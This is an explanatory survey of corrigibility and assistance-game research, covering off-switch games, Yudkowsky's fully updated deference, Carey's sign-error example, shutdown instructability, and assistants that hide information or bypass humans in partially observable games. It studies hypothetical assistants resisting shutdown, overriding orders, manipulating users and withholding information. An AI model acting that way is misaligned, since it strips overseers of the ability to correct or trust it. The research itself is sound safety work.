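For example, if the machine's expected value is 4 from its task and 0 from shutting down, a correction of 4 is added to the value of shutting down. Both outcomes are then worth 4, so the machine has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. This works even if the machine is certain of its goal and the person presses the switch at random.

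But Soares and colleagues found serious flaws in the method. An indifferent machine has no reason to keep its switch working. If it were writing software to control heavy machinery, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone pressed the switch. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the coding assistant would give up to 4 to have a broken switch repaired if the programmer was reliable.

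The indifferent machine also plans as if the switch will never be pressed, which can lead it to arrange a press itself. Suppose it earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But if the machine builds an arm that presses the switch after tails, the switch stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The machine counts only those cases, so it calculates that the plan is worth 10 and builds the arm.

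Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty would solve the problem either. They worried that a machine could be uncertain about its goal and still resist people who tried to correct the way it learns that goal.

More recent methods train machines to be neutral about how long they keep running. Thorstad discusses agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to get more time. Their training rewards them for having short and long runs equally often, and for collecting as many coins as possible within each run. Thorstad objects that such an agent passes up the longer run half the time, no matter how many more coins it offers.

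Other researchers keep the assistant's interest in the task but rank it below deference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give shutdown instructions strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant a separate reward for waiting, large enough to override its other rewards. In a one-step off-switch game, this assistant always waits for the human's decision, even if it is certain of the goal and the human is as unreliable as a toddler. Nayebi proves that an assistant can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that shutting down is itself safe on average, and that the human presses the switch whenever she should expect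 the action to turn out worse than shutting down.

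## When the assistant is confident of the wrong goal

In the off-switch game, the assistant waits because it thinks the human may know that its plan is bad. Suppose the coding assistant wrongly rules this out. It is certain that deleting the old test data is worth +10, although there is really a 20% chance that the deletion is worth −20. If the programmer makes the wrong choice with probability e, the assistant calculates that waiting earns

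10 × (1 − e),

and that deleting the folder at once earns 10. With a perfectly reliable programmer, the two are equal and it has no reason to wait. If she errs even 1% of the time, it prefers to act. The true averages are 4 for acting and 7.88 for waiting.

Her objections cannot correct the mistake, because the assistant gives her actual goal a probability of zero and no evidence can raise that. It therefore attributes every refusal to human error. With a 1% error rate, two independent refusals would have raised a starting probability of 0.1% to 91%. But an assistant that starts at 0.1% has no reason to wait for them, because it waits only if it starts above about 0.5%.

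### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a programming mistake can have the same effect. In his example, the human recommends an action and the assistant decides whether to follow the recommendation. A safe action earns 1. A risky action earns 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and both values are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that makes the assistant count the −50 as +54.

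A faulty assistant expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes this action whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of cases the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The reward is at most 2 in the other 95% of cases, so the expected reward is negative whatever the human does.

Carey then adds an option to shut down, worth 0 to the human, and tries several ways of making the assistant use it.

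| Design | What the faulty assistant does when told to shut down | Best expected reward for the human |
|---|---|---|
| the assistant decides whether to obey | carries on | negative |
| a built-in override forces it to obey | shuts down | 0.9 |
| override, but the assistant can avoid the situation where it works | avoids it | negative |
| override, plus a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, but so does a working assistant | 0 |
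| override, plus as much reward for shutting down as for carrying on; avoiding the override loses a little | shuts down | positive |
| the same, but avoiding the override gains a little | avoids it | negative |

The last two designs use a simple version of Armstrong's utility indifference. Their success depends on whether the assistant makes a trivial gain or a trivial loss. Carey thinks a gain is as realistic as a loss, since the assistant might, for example, find another use for the computing resources that the shutdown mechanism takes up.

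The probabilities are invented, so the example shows only that such failures are possible. The off-switch theorem offers no protection against them because it assumes that the assistant reasons correctly from a correct prior and reward function, whereas people need an off switch most when the designers have got something wrong. Carey therefore calls for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override everything else. The assistant should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions contains errors. He thinks a system of this kind could be described as an assistance game, but he does not construct one.

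### When there is nothing more to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an assistant can lose its reason to defer even if it works as designed. He calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*.

Suppose an assistant maintains a large program and thinks the programmer wants one of three things: for it to be fast, compact or easy to read. The assistant starts to make the program faster, sees her reach for the off switch, and rules out speed. Achieving the right goal is worth 100 and achieving the wrong one is worth nothing, so choosing between the other two at random is worth 50 on average. If the assistant lets her switch it off, she will finish the work herself, less well, with a result worth 60, so shutting down is better. With ten possible goals left, a random choice would be worth only 10 on average, and the case for shutting down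 would be stronger.

But the assistant has another option. It can avoid being switched off, watch her until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If the delay subtracts 10, this earns 90. Yudkowsky's general argument runs as follows:

1. The assistant defers because the human knows something about the goal that it does not.
2. Her decisions can help only if they depend on the goal, so the assistant can learn about the goal by observing her.
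3. Once it expects to learn nothing more of use, it averages over the goals that remain possible and treats the average as fixed.
4. If it is more capable than she is, it expects to achieve this fixed goal better than she would. It then has no reason to let her switch it off.
5. A capable assistant can foresee all this, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.
6. Nobody knows how to write down a prior that would lead from the evidence to what people really want. The fixed goal is therefore probably wrong, and the assistant will resist attempts to correct it, including changes to the prior.

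If a designer tried to block the argument by making the assistant believe that it cannot learn the goal from what people do, the assistant would also have no reason to think that a person reaching for the switch knows better.

The argument is weaker if people can repair the assistant. A reader points out in a comment on Yudkowsky's page that people who switch an assistant off would probably restart an improved version instead of carrying on alone. If the new version would earn 95 in the example, the present one should accept shutdown. But the present assistant will conclude this only if it expects the new version to pursue what the present one regards as the right goal.

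*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, uses a small extension of the off-switch game to show the assistant's incentive to stay on. The assistant can propose either of two actions. The human rejects the first and tells the assistant to shut down. If the game lasted one round, the assistant would obey, but it lasts 100, so the assistant does better to stay on and find out whether she would like the second action.

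Freedman and Gleave remove this incentive by letting the human answer "wait". She can then reject one action without ending the game, so an instruction to shut down implies that the other action is bad too. This relies on her answering correctly, which is harder when she has to judge a long plan, but an assistant that asked about every small step would be too annoying to use. The failure is also fairly mild, because their disobedient assistants usually pause or become more cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the plan she has just rejected.

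### Whether the right goal is among the possibilities

An obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that the assistant should stop deferring once it has learned the right goal. If it knows that the programmer wants readable code and she tries to switch it off by mistake, ignoring her gives her what she wants. The dispute is then about whether the assistant could become confident of the wrong goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about this problem. In its example, an AI has learned to care about people's favourite colour but is sure that they want the universe filled with paperclips. Russell objected that this could happen only if the designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. He added that the prior need not include the exact goal. If the closest goal it did include gave people 99.9% of the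 possible reward, they would probably still be far better off than without help. He also pointed out that staying on to observe is an action, so the assistant has a reason to ask permission unless it is sure that doing so is harmless.

Yudkowsky replied that the assistant stops deferring once further evidence is no longer worth the trouble of collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule that people now know how to write to produce a goal so far from human values that acting on it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that never needed correcting, but it would not make the AI accept correction, so programmers who had left out one line of code could not go back and add it.

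Russell considers it real progress to specify how to learn a goal instead of specifying the goal. He compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that this makes it easier to arrive at the right goal, but not that it makes an AI with the wrong goal easier to switch off. His argument about switching off seems sound, and Carey's example supports it. How much it matters depends on how close a practical prior can get to people's real goals, and neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offered evidence on that.

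Suppose the programmer in the coding task wants the entries in reverse order, but the assistant considers only the original order, with a probability of 60%, and a sorted list, with 40%. It offers the two versions in turn, and she rejects both every time. If the assistant assumes that she rejects a wrong version 95% of the time and a right one 5% of the time, each pair of rejections has the same probability under both goals, 0.95 × 0.05. After ten rejections, it still gives the original order a probability of 60%. The ten rejections had a probability of only about one in four million under either goal, but updating by Bayes' rule depends only on how well the goals explain the rejections relative to each other, so the assistant can't tell from its updated probabilities that neither goal fits.

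### When disobedience helps

An assistant that is wrong about the human's goal may do better to obey orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares obedience with acting on an inferred goal. In each round of the paper's game, the human orders an action, and the assistant either carries it out or chooses another. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights, θ.

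If the assistant's model is correct, an assistant that acts on its average estimate of θ does at least as well in every round, on average, as one that always obeys. The first assistant always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. With a noisily rational human, it gradually learns θ, until it follows her orders only when they are the best available. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually improve on her orders, but the longer it takes to learn θ.

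Milli and colleagues also study an assistant that uses maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the human's orders so far most probable. This assistant obeys the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one. Having the wrong value of β doesn't change its actions, because the error scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It can change the actions of an assistant that uses the average estimate, because β determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

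A correct list of features matters more. Suppose the assistant thinks that the programmer cares only about speed. Of three software libraries, she orders the one of medium speed because she needs its licence. The fastest library would be best if she liked speed and the slowest if she disliked it, so the medium one is never the best choice and the assistant overrides her. If its list of features also included the licence, the assistant could make sense of the order and obey it.

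In simulations, assistants with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Assistants with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

Extra features have drawbacks outside such small games. As with any wider prior, the assistant generally needs more evidence before it can help. Lazarski and Fisac's pragmatic assistant sometimes needs only a single action as evidence, but the right goal must still be on its list of possible goals. Carey also warns that designers would have to approximate the Bayesian reasoning, which could introduce further errors.

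### Testing for a missing feature

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the assistant to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether the weights it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If it has the right features, the weights nearly always lead to the same action. If they often don't, as with the medium-speed library, the assistant keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimate of θ. In simulations, this assistant did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

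The test detects only errors that make the human's orders hard to explain. Carey describes one it misses. Suppose the assistant's software treats archiving a folder and deleting it as the same action, "clear", which it always carries out by deleting. When the programmer orders it to archive folders, the assistant reads each order as "clear" and predicts her orders perfectly. It passes the test and keeps deleting her folders. If the software confused shutting down with another action in this way, the assistant could pass the test and ignore every instruction to shut down.

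### Defining control without relying on uncertainty

Other researchers start from the behaviour that people want and ask what would guarantee it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define an assistant as "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** It shuts down whenever the human asks.
- **Vigilance.** It makes sure that she asks whenever, given what she knows, shutting down would be better for her. It therefore cannot deceive or threaten her into leaving it on.
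- **Caution.** Shutting it down leaves her no worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome. This rules out an assistant that makes itself indispensable, for instance by taking over an electricity network that would fail without it.

They prove that an assistant that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected reward of at least zero. Obedience and vigilance also protect her if her wishes change, since she does at least as well as she would by shutting the assistant down, as long as the change does not make her less vigilant. An assistant that works out for itself when to shut down needs less supervision but does not give her this protection.

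The solution of an assistance game can violate these conditions. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a human wants one of three things. The assistant gets slightly more reward if it manipulates her, but the manipulation changes her answer when it asks what she wants. If it knows how her answer will change, it can work out what she really wants and get more than ⅔. If it is wrong about the change, it gets −⅔. An assistant that doesn't manipulate her and does what she says gets ⅔ in both cases. Obedience therefore still protects her when the assistant is wrong about how she responds to manipulation rather than about the possible goals.

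Vigilance and caution are hard to enforce because they are defined in terms of the human's true reward. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that enforces all three conditions, but it requires this reward as an input, and designers who knew the reward could program it into the assistant directly. They suggest approximations, such as training the assistant to explain the consequences of its plans or to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. How closely these approximations meet the conditions is an open question.

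### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's separate reward for waiting does not depend on what the assistant believes about the goal. The assistant's five objectives, in order of priority, are to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task.

In the folder example, the task can change the total by at most 30, from −20 to +10. Another objective gives the assistant 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. This objective outweighs the task if its weight is more than 15, though the other objectives raise the weight required. With enough weight on it, the assistant always waits, which still helps the programmer only if she is wrong less than a third of the time.

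Designers would have to train the assistant to recognise truthfulness and irreversible effects, and could get these wrong too. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in the learned objectives and in the assistant's planning. He proves a similar result for longer interactions, but under very restrictive conditions. The safety margins between the objectives must exceed a bound on what the assistant could gain or lose later. With his definitions, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, which means a reward two steps away counts for at most about 1% of a reward now. A useful assistant would have to look much further ahead.

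Nayebi's priorities also offer no protection once somebody has changed them. He proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the priorities, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Recent work has moved towards methods of this kind. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts Carey's criticism that an assistant with a wrong prior can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent this. It points to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that are neutral about how long they run, which would work even if the agents were certain of their goal. Benavoli and colleagues still defend assistance games, but acknowledge that nobody knows how an AI should keep updating its beliefs, and suggest starting with the shutdown problem, which they consider more tractable.

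Thorstad questions whether an assistant has to accept shutdown in every situation. He argues that the right behaviour can vary with the circumstances, so researchers should specify when an agent must comply. He also drops the usual requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request. If an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, it may be good for the agent to encourage people to switch it off.

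## When the players see different things

Most of the failures so far begin with an error, such as a prior that leaves out the right goal or a human who presses the wrong button. Even without an error, an assistant may still bypass a rational human, or keep things from her, if the two see different parts of the world. In the basic game, both players see the whole state and only θ is private. But in practice, an assistant that has just read a large codebase knows things about it that the programmer does not, and she knows things about her computer that the assistant does not.

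Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study this situation. A partially observable assistance game has all the parts of the basic game and three more: a set of things the human might observe, a set of things the assistant might observe, and a rule

O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ)

that gives the probability of each pair of observations after both players have acted and the world has moved to state s′. Each player has to act on what that player alone has observed and done, though the human also knows θ. Because the assistant's action aᴬ appears in the rule, the assistant can sometimes change what the human sees without changing anything else.

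These games are harder to solve. The imaginary coordinator simplified the basic game because the assistant had no private information. When both players have some, finding the optimal policy pair is in general as hard as solving any other two-agent Dec-POMDP. If the players could tell each other everything, the game would become a POMDP again.

### What counts as interference

An assistant's action is observation interference if the assistant could have given the human a more informative view through another action with the same effect on the world and on the reward. One view is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first by leaving things out or adding noise, but could not do the reverse. For example, a full error log is more informative than a shortened one, because anyone with the full log can shorten it but nobody can recover the full log from the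 shortened one alone. An assistant that shows only the shortened log is interfering if showing the full one would have had the same effect on the world and on the reward.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". They prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, because she can allow for what the assistant hides. Interference then makes her less certain but does not mislead her, though few real users know their assistant's policy well enough for this to apply.

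### Hiding things to share what it knows

In the first example, an assistant installs CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics cards, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so she does not run it and earns 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its own failures, whereas RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

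Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the assistant has no private information, meaning the human could work out from her own observations everything the assistant has observed. Then there is always an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never takes an interfering action.

The result changes when the assistant knows something that the human does not. In the next example, the human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, out of ten in all, and installs one. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with her other software. It cannot send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. She earns 1 if she installs a compatible version and 0 otherwise. Suppose five versions are available and two of them are compatible. If she picks at random from all five, she earns 0.4 on average. If the assistant removes the three incompatible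 versions, she earns 1 whichever she picks.

In this game, the assistant interferes in every optimal policy pair. The human does not need to know about the interference, because she can pick any version on the list, just as she would if the list were unchanged.

The assistant removes versions only because it has no better way to tell her which ones are compatible. If it can send her any message without penalty, there is again an optimal policy pair with no interfering actions. It could leave the list alone and send her that information. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can write to their users, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

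### Why this fits with the value of information

The statistician David Blackwell has a counterpart to Good's theorem on free information. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) restates it as saying that adding noise to a signal never raises a single decision-maker's expected reward, whatever she has to decide. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) points out that she can always ignore information she does not need. Yet removing versions from the list raises the human's reward from 0.4 to 1.

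This is because what the assistant removes depends on what it knows. If it removed versions at random, the human would only lose information. But if she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible ones, she can tell from the shortened list which versions will work, which she couldn't tell from the full list. Nobody could work out either list from the other alone. So the assistant's policy as a whole does not make her view less informative, even though its individual actions count as interference.

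Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant does not interfere at the level of whole policies. Their proof extends to a team the idea of ignoring information. If the assistant's policy interferes, they replace it with a more informative one that has the same effects on the world. The human can then mentally add the noise back and act exactly as before, so the reward cannot fall.

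The definition also covers some innocent behaviour. If an assistant knows a door is locked and so doesn't try the handle, it is interfering at the policy level, because trying the handle would have shown the human that the door was locked and changed nothing else.

The theorem requires a shared reward. When players have different interests, information can hurt the player who receives it, because the others change their behaviour. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI that advises a defender against an attacker. In some games, even a competent AI that tries to help leaves the defender worse off, because the attacker knows about the AI and acts differently. In others, the AI must reveal only part of what it knows to help the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker.

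### Changing the options to learn a preference

An assistant can also have a reason to interfere when the human has the private information. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a human chooses between two computers in a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics-card (GPU) or ordinary processor (CPU) work, and a little about whether AMD or Intel made its processor. The assistant knows neither preference and must later choose between a GPU and a CPU computer for her.

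Suppose both computers on offer today are CPU machines, one of each brand, and all her possible preferences are equally likely. If she sees the true options, she picks the brand she prefers and earns 1, but the assistant learns nothing about GPU versus CPU. It has to guess later, when a correct choice earns 10, so the average total is 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant makes one machine look like a GPU machine, she chooses by type and reveals her stronger preference. She gets the brand she prefers only half the time, but the assistant always chooses correctly later, so the average total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

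The players could also earn 10.5 without the false label by agreeing that choosing the first machine means "I prefer GPUs" and choosing the second means "I prefer CPUs". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because the human would have to ignore her actual preference between the two machines. They assume instead that she acts naively, meaning that she takes whatever earns the most immediately if her choice cannot affect the state of the world.

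If both players can send free messages, she can say that she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy pair in this case in which the human is naive and the assistant does not interfere, either in single actions or in its policy as a whole. They acknowledge that an assistant making a single decision could just ask, but they have in mind an assistant that makes so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden. Even then, a false label is a drastic way to avoid a question. It earns more reward here partly because the reward gives no weight to whether she sees the truth.

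### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

With a noisily rational human, the assistant can have a reason to interfere even if neither player has private information. Suppose she has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting earns 0, and the better one earns either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which says which setting is better and by how much, or a summary that says only which is better. If β is 1, her expected rewards are

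manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e / (e + 1) ≈ 3.862

summary: 4 × e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.928.

With the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1, and almost never when it is 7. With the summary, she always expects the better setting to be worth 4 more than the other, so she picks the wrong one about 2% of the time.

Whether the manual or the summary is better depends on β. If β is 0.5, the manual yields about 3.71 and the summary 3.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that for a low enough β, full information is always at least as good as hiding details. For a high enough β, hiding details is better if they show only how much better the best option is, not which option it is.

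The gain from the summary is less than 2%, and it arises only because the simulated human chooses less carefully when she learns from the manual that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula doesn't include length. People may well do better with summaries for other reasons, but testing that would require experiments with people.

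### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding products has both a benefit and a drawback. There are five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human makes a noisily rational choice among the rest, based on their first numbers. The assistant's best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any number it cannot see as ½.

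The rules determine the exact average reward for two extreme cases, a human who picks at random and one who always picks the highest number she sees.

| Products hidden | Random human; assistant sees 2 numbers | Reliable human; assistant sees none | Reliable human; assistant sees 2 | Reliable human; assistant sees all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
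| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

If the human chooses at random, the assistant should hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her, even though it knows less than she does. If she chooses reliably, it should hide nothing when it has no private information and hide more products as it learns more, but never so many that she can't use what she knows. The simulations followed the same pattern across a range of values of β. They involved only one game and no real people, and the simulated human never tried to work out why a product was missing.

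### Bypassing a rational human

In the original off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant has no reason to bypass the decision of a rational human who knows everything it knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop the assumption about her knowledge in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The assistant has the same three options, but each player sees only part of the situation.

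In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy or modern, but cannot tell her. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code earns 0, and running it earns the following rewards.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
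| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her decision. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she accepts. The average reward is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking her only about modern code. She still refuses on 1.0 and accepts on 2.0, and the average reward rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. These policies are the only optimal pair. If the assistant asked about legacy code, she would give the wrong answer on both versions, because she could not tell that the code was legacy. The assistant bypasses her even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

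Garber and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the assistant's observations add no information about the situation to the human's. Some optimal policy pair then has the assistant always wait, even if the human does not know everything. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to wait. Full communication also solves the problem. If the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had, it could always ask, and the average reward would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

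### Why better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more, or the assistant less, can make the assistant wait less often, though one might expect the opposite. A variant of the file game has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all equally likely.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
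| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and accepts on 2.0. The assistant does best to wait with both types of code, and the average reward is 1. If she sees the full version number, she also accepts on 1.1, because type B code works well there. But with type A code, she is then wrong on both 1.0 and 1.1. The assistant now does best to run type A code without asking, which raises the average reward to 4/3. If it always waited, the average would be 7/6.

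Taking information away from the assistant can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. This always helps a novice, but helps an expert only if there are many bugs. If the assistant can count the bugs, it asks first when there are few or some, and acts without asking when there are many. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it acts without asking in both cases, and the average reward falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

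Extra messages can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant sees one of three situations, two of them rare. If it cannot send messages, it always waits, and the average reward is 7.5. With two possible messages, it does best to act at once in the common situation and wait only in the rare ones, telling the human which one it sees. The average reward rises to 9.75, but the assistant waits only 10% of the time if each rare situation has a probability of 5%. With a third message, it can report every situation and always wait, which raises the average reward to 10.25.

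In all these games, more information or communication never lowers the reward of the optimal pair of policies. It makes new combinations of decisions possible, and the best of these may involve more waiting or less.

A human who does not consider why the assistant is asking can do worse when she knows more. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, she earns ½ on average with a vague view of her situation and ⅓ with an exact one. The exact view leads her to refuse an action that looks slightly bad on average, although the assistant knows when it is good. With the vague view, she approves the action and the assistant screens out the bad cases. An assistant that controlled what she saw would therefore have a reason to keep her view vague.

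### Making a question count as a warning

A question can itself be informative, but only if the human takes it that way. Tong builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI decides whether to act or ask and a human decides whether to trust or oversee it, and gives each player private information. In the warehouse example, the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf bracket is failing. Going ahead is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is not, or

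0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

on average. If she sees the robot's question as routine, she will therefore approve. The robot expects this, so it saves the 100 that asking would take and brings down the shelf.

If the operator knows that the robot asks only when there is danger, she stops the robot when it asks. With an even chance that the operator cares about the damage, this raises the average reward by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are rare enough to be informative. Otherwise the operator may learn about the danger only from repeated accidents.

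Nayebi's assistant ranks waiting above the task, so it would wait in the file game whatever either player knew. It therefore avoids the effects that Garber and colleagues found. If the assistant could not describe the code, the reward would fall from 1.75 to 1. If it could, asking every time would earn 2. Its separate reward for truthfulness would not make it describe the code, because by Nayebi's definition an assistant that says nothing is fully truthful.

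### Judging an assistant that withholds information

A user who discovers that her assistant has left something out cannot conclude that it has a bad objective. It may have left out software that would not work, or it may have been flattering her. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, led an AI to disclose information selectively. In both cases the user gets incomplete information, so she needs to know why the assistant left something out.

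A useful check is whether the assistant could easily have told the human what it knew. The assistants that shortened the CUDA list and mislabelled the computer had a good reason only because the players could not talk freely. When an assistant could write "these three versions are incompatible" but silently deletes them, its behaviour is harder to excuse. The deletion still does not prove bad intent, because the theorems guarantee only that some optimal policy pair avoids interference. A person who makes mistakes may also do better with less detail, even when the players can talk freely.

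She also can't assume that an assistant with the right objective will consult her. Garber and colleagues argue that she might object to being bypassed even when it earns her a higher reward, because the reward in the model may not capture everything she wants. For example, the owner of the computer in the file game may want to decide for herself what runs on it. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

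Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. In the CUDA example, the assistant could add a note that it has hidden the incompatible versions, with a button to show them. The human would still earn 1 and could check the assistant's judgement.

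## What "provably beneficial" means and what has been proved

The optimal assistants in these examples sometimes hide things from the human or act without asking her, yet they earn her more reward than assistants that do neither. Russell's phrase "provably beneficial" is about whether people would be glad to have an assistant that solves the game. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, he treats this as a research goal and proposes to define a formal problem, assume that a machine solves it arbitrarily well, and prove that people are then better off with the machine than without it. Researchers would then gradually make the problem more realistic.

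In *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, Russell (2024) looks for a problem where "we are guaranteed to be happy with the result" however well a machine solves it. In an assistance game the machine's reward is the human's own, so a better solution gives her more of what she wants. If a machine instead pursues a fixed objective and that objective is wrong, a better solution does more harm. Russell thinks researchers can prove, "under certain assumptions", that people will be happy with the solution to an assistance game. If so, developers could build AI that is safe by construction, without having to test it afterwards. He compares the usual approach, building AI first and making it safe later, to trying to make something safe after it comes out of an alien spaceship.

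### An assistant can always do nothing

The central result, stated in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that, under certain assumptions about the prior, an assistant that solves the game has non-negative value to people. The simplest proof relies on the assistant's option to do nothing.

Let π₀ be the human's best policy when she works alone. If she follows π₀ next to an assistant that never acts, she earns what she would have earned without it. These two policies are one of the pairs available in the game, and the optimal pair is by definition at least as good as any other. Therefore

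reward of the optimal pair ≥ reward of (π₀, do nothing) = reward of working alone,

where each reward is an expected total, averaged over the prior.

In the coding task, suppose the programmer would spend time worth 5 writing the function herself, so she earns 5 alone. The optimal pair earns 9.8, so the assistant is worth 4.8 to her.

An assistant that does nothing must leave the human in the same position as she would be in without it. This condition fails if she pays a subscription, because she loses the fee even if the assistant never acts. It can also fail if other people behave differently because she has an assistant, as when an attacker knows that an AI is advising the defender.

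A second version of the proof does not require the human to be rational. If the assistant knows her policy, whatever it is, and plays a best response to it, she does at least as well as she would by following the same policy next to an idle assistant. But she may follow a different policy with an assistant than she would alone. Suppose the programmer stops checking her code once she has help, and would earn only 3 alone without checking. The proof then guarantees her only 3, although she used to earn 5.

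### An average over people

The guarantee is about the average under the prior, so some people can lose. Suppose a household assistant finds old papers on the kitchen table, and the rubbish collection comes before the owner wakes up. Throwing the papers out is worth 5 to 90% of owners and −20 to the other 10%. On average this earns

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5,

so the optimal assistant throws them out. One owner in ten loses 20, and the theorem still holds.

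The average also has to use the right prior. If 30% of owners want to keep their papers, throwing them out is worth −2.5 on average, but an assistant that believes the figure is 10% will still throw them out. This is why Russell's statement of the result includes assumptions about the "support and bias" of the prior. The support is the set of goals that have nonzero probability under the prior, and a biased prior gives some goals too much probability and others too little.

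A veto would protect each owner individually. Suppose an owner can leave a note telling the assistant to do nothing, writing it takes no effort, and the assistant always obeys. She can then get at least what she would have had alone, whatever her goal and whatever the prior. But she has to know when she needs the note, and the assistant has to obey it even when it is sure she is mistaken. Carey's sign error shows that solving an assistance game with a wrong prior or reward function does not ensure such obedience.

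### Approximate solutions and the human's half

The do-nothing proof applies to the optimal pair, which is infeasible to compute in most games. Lazarski and Fisac describe planning over beliefs as still intractable for an assistant that must choose its actions as it goes, even though earlier work reduced the computation exponentially.

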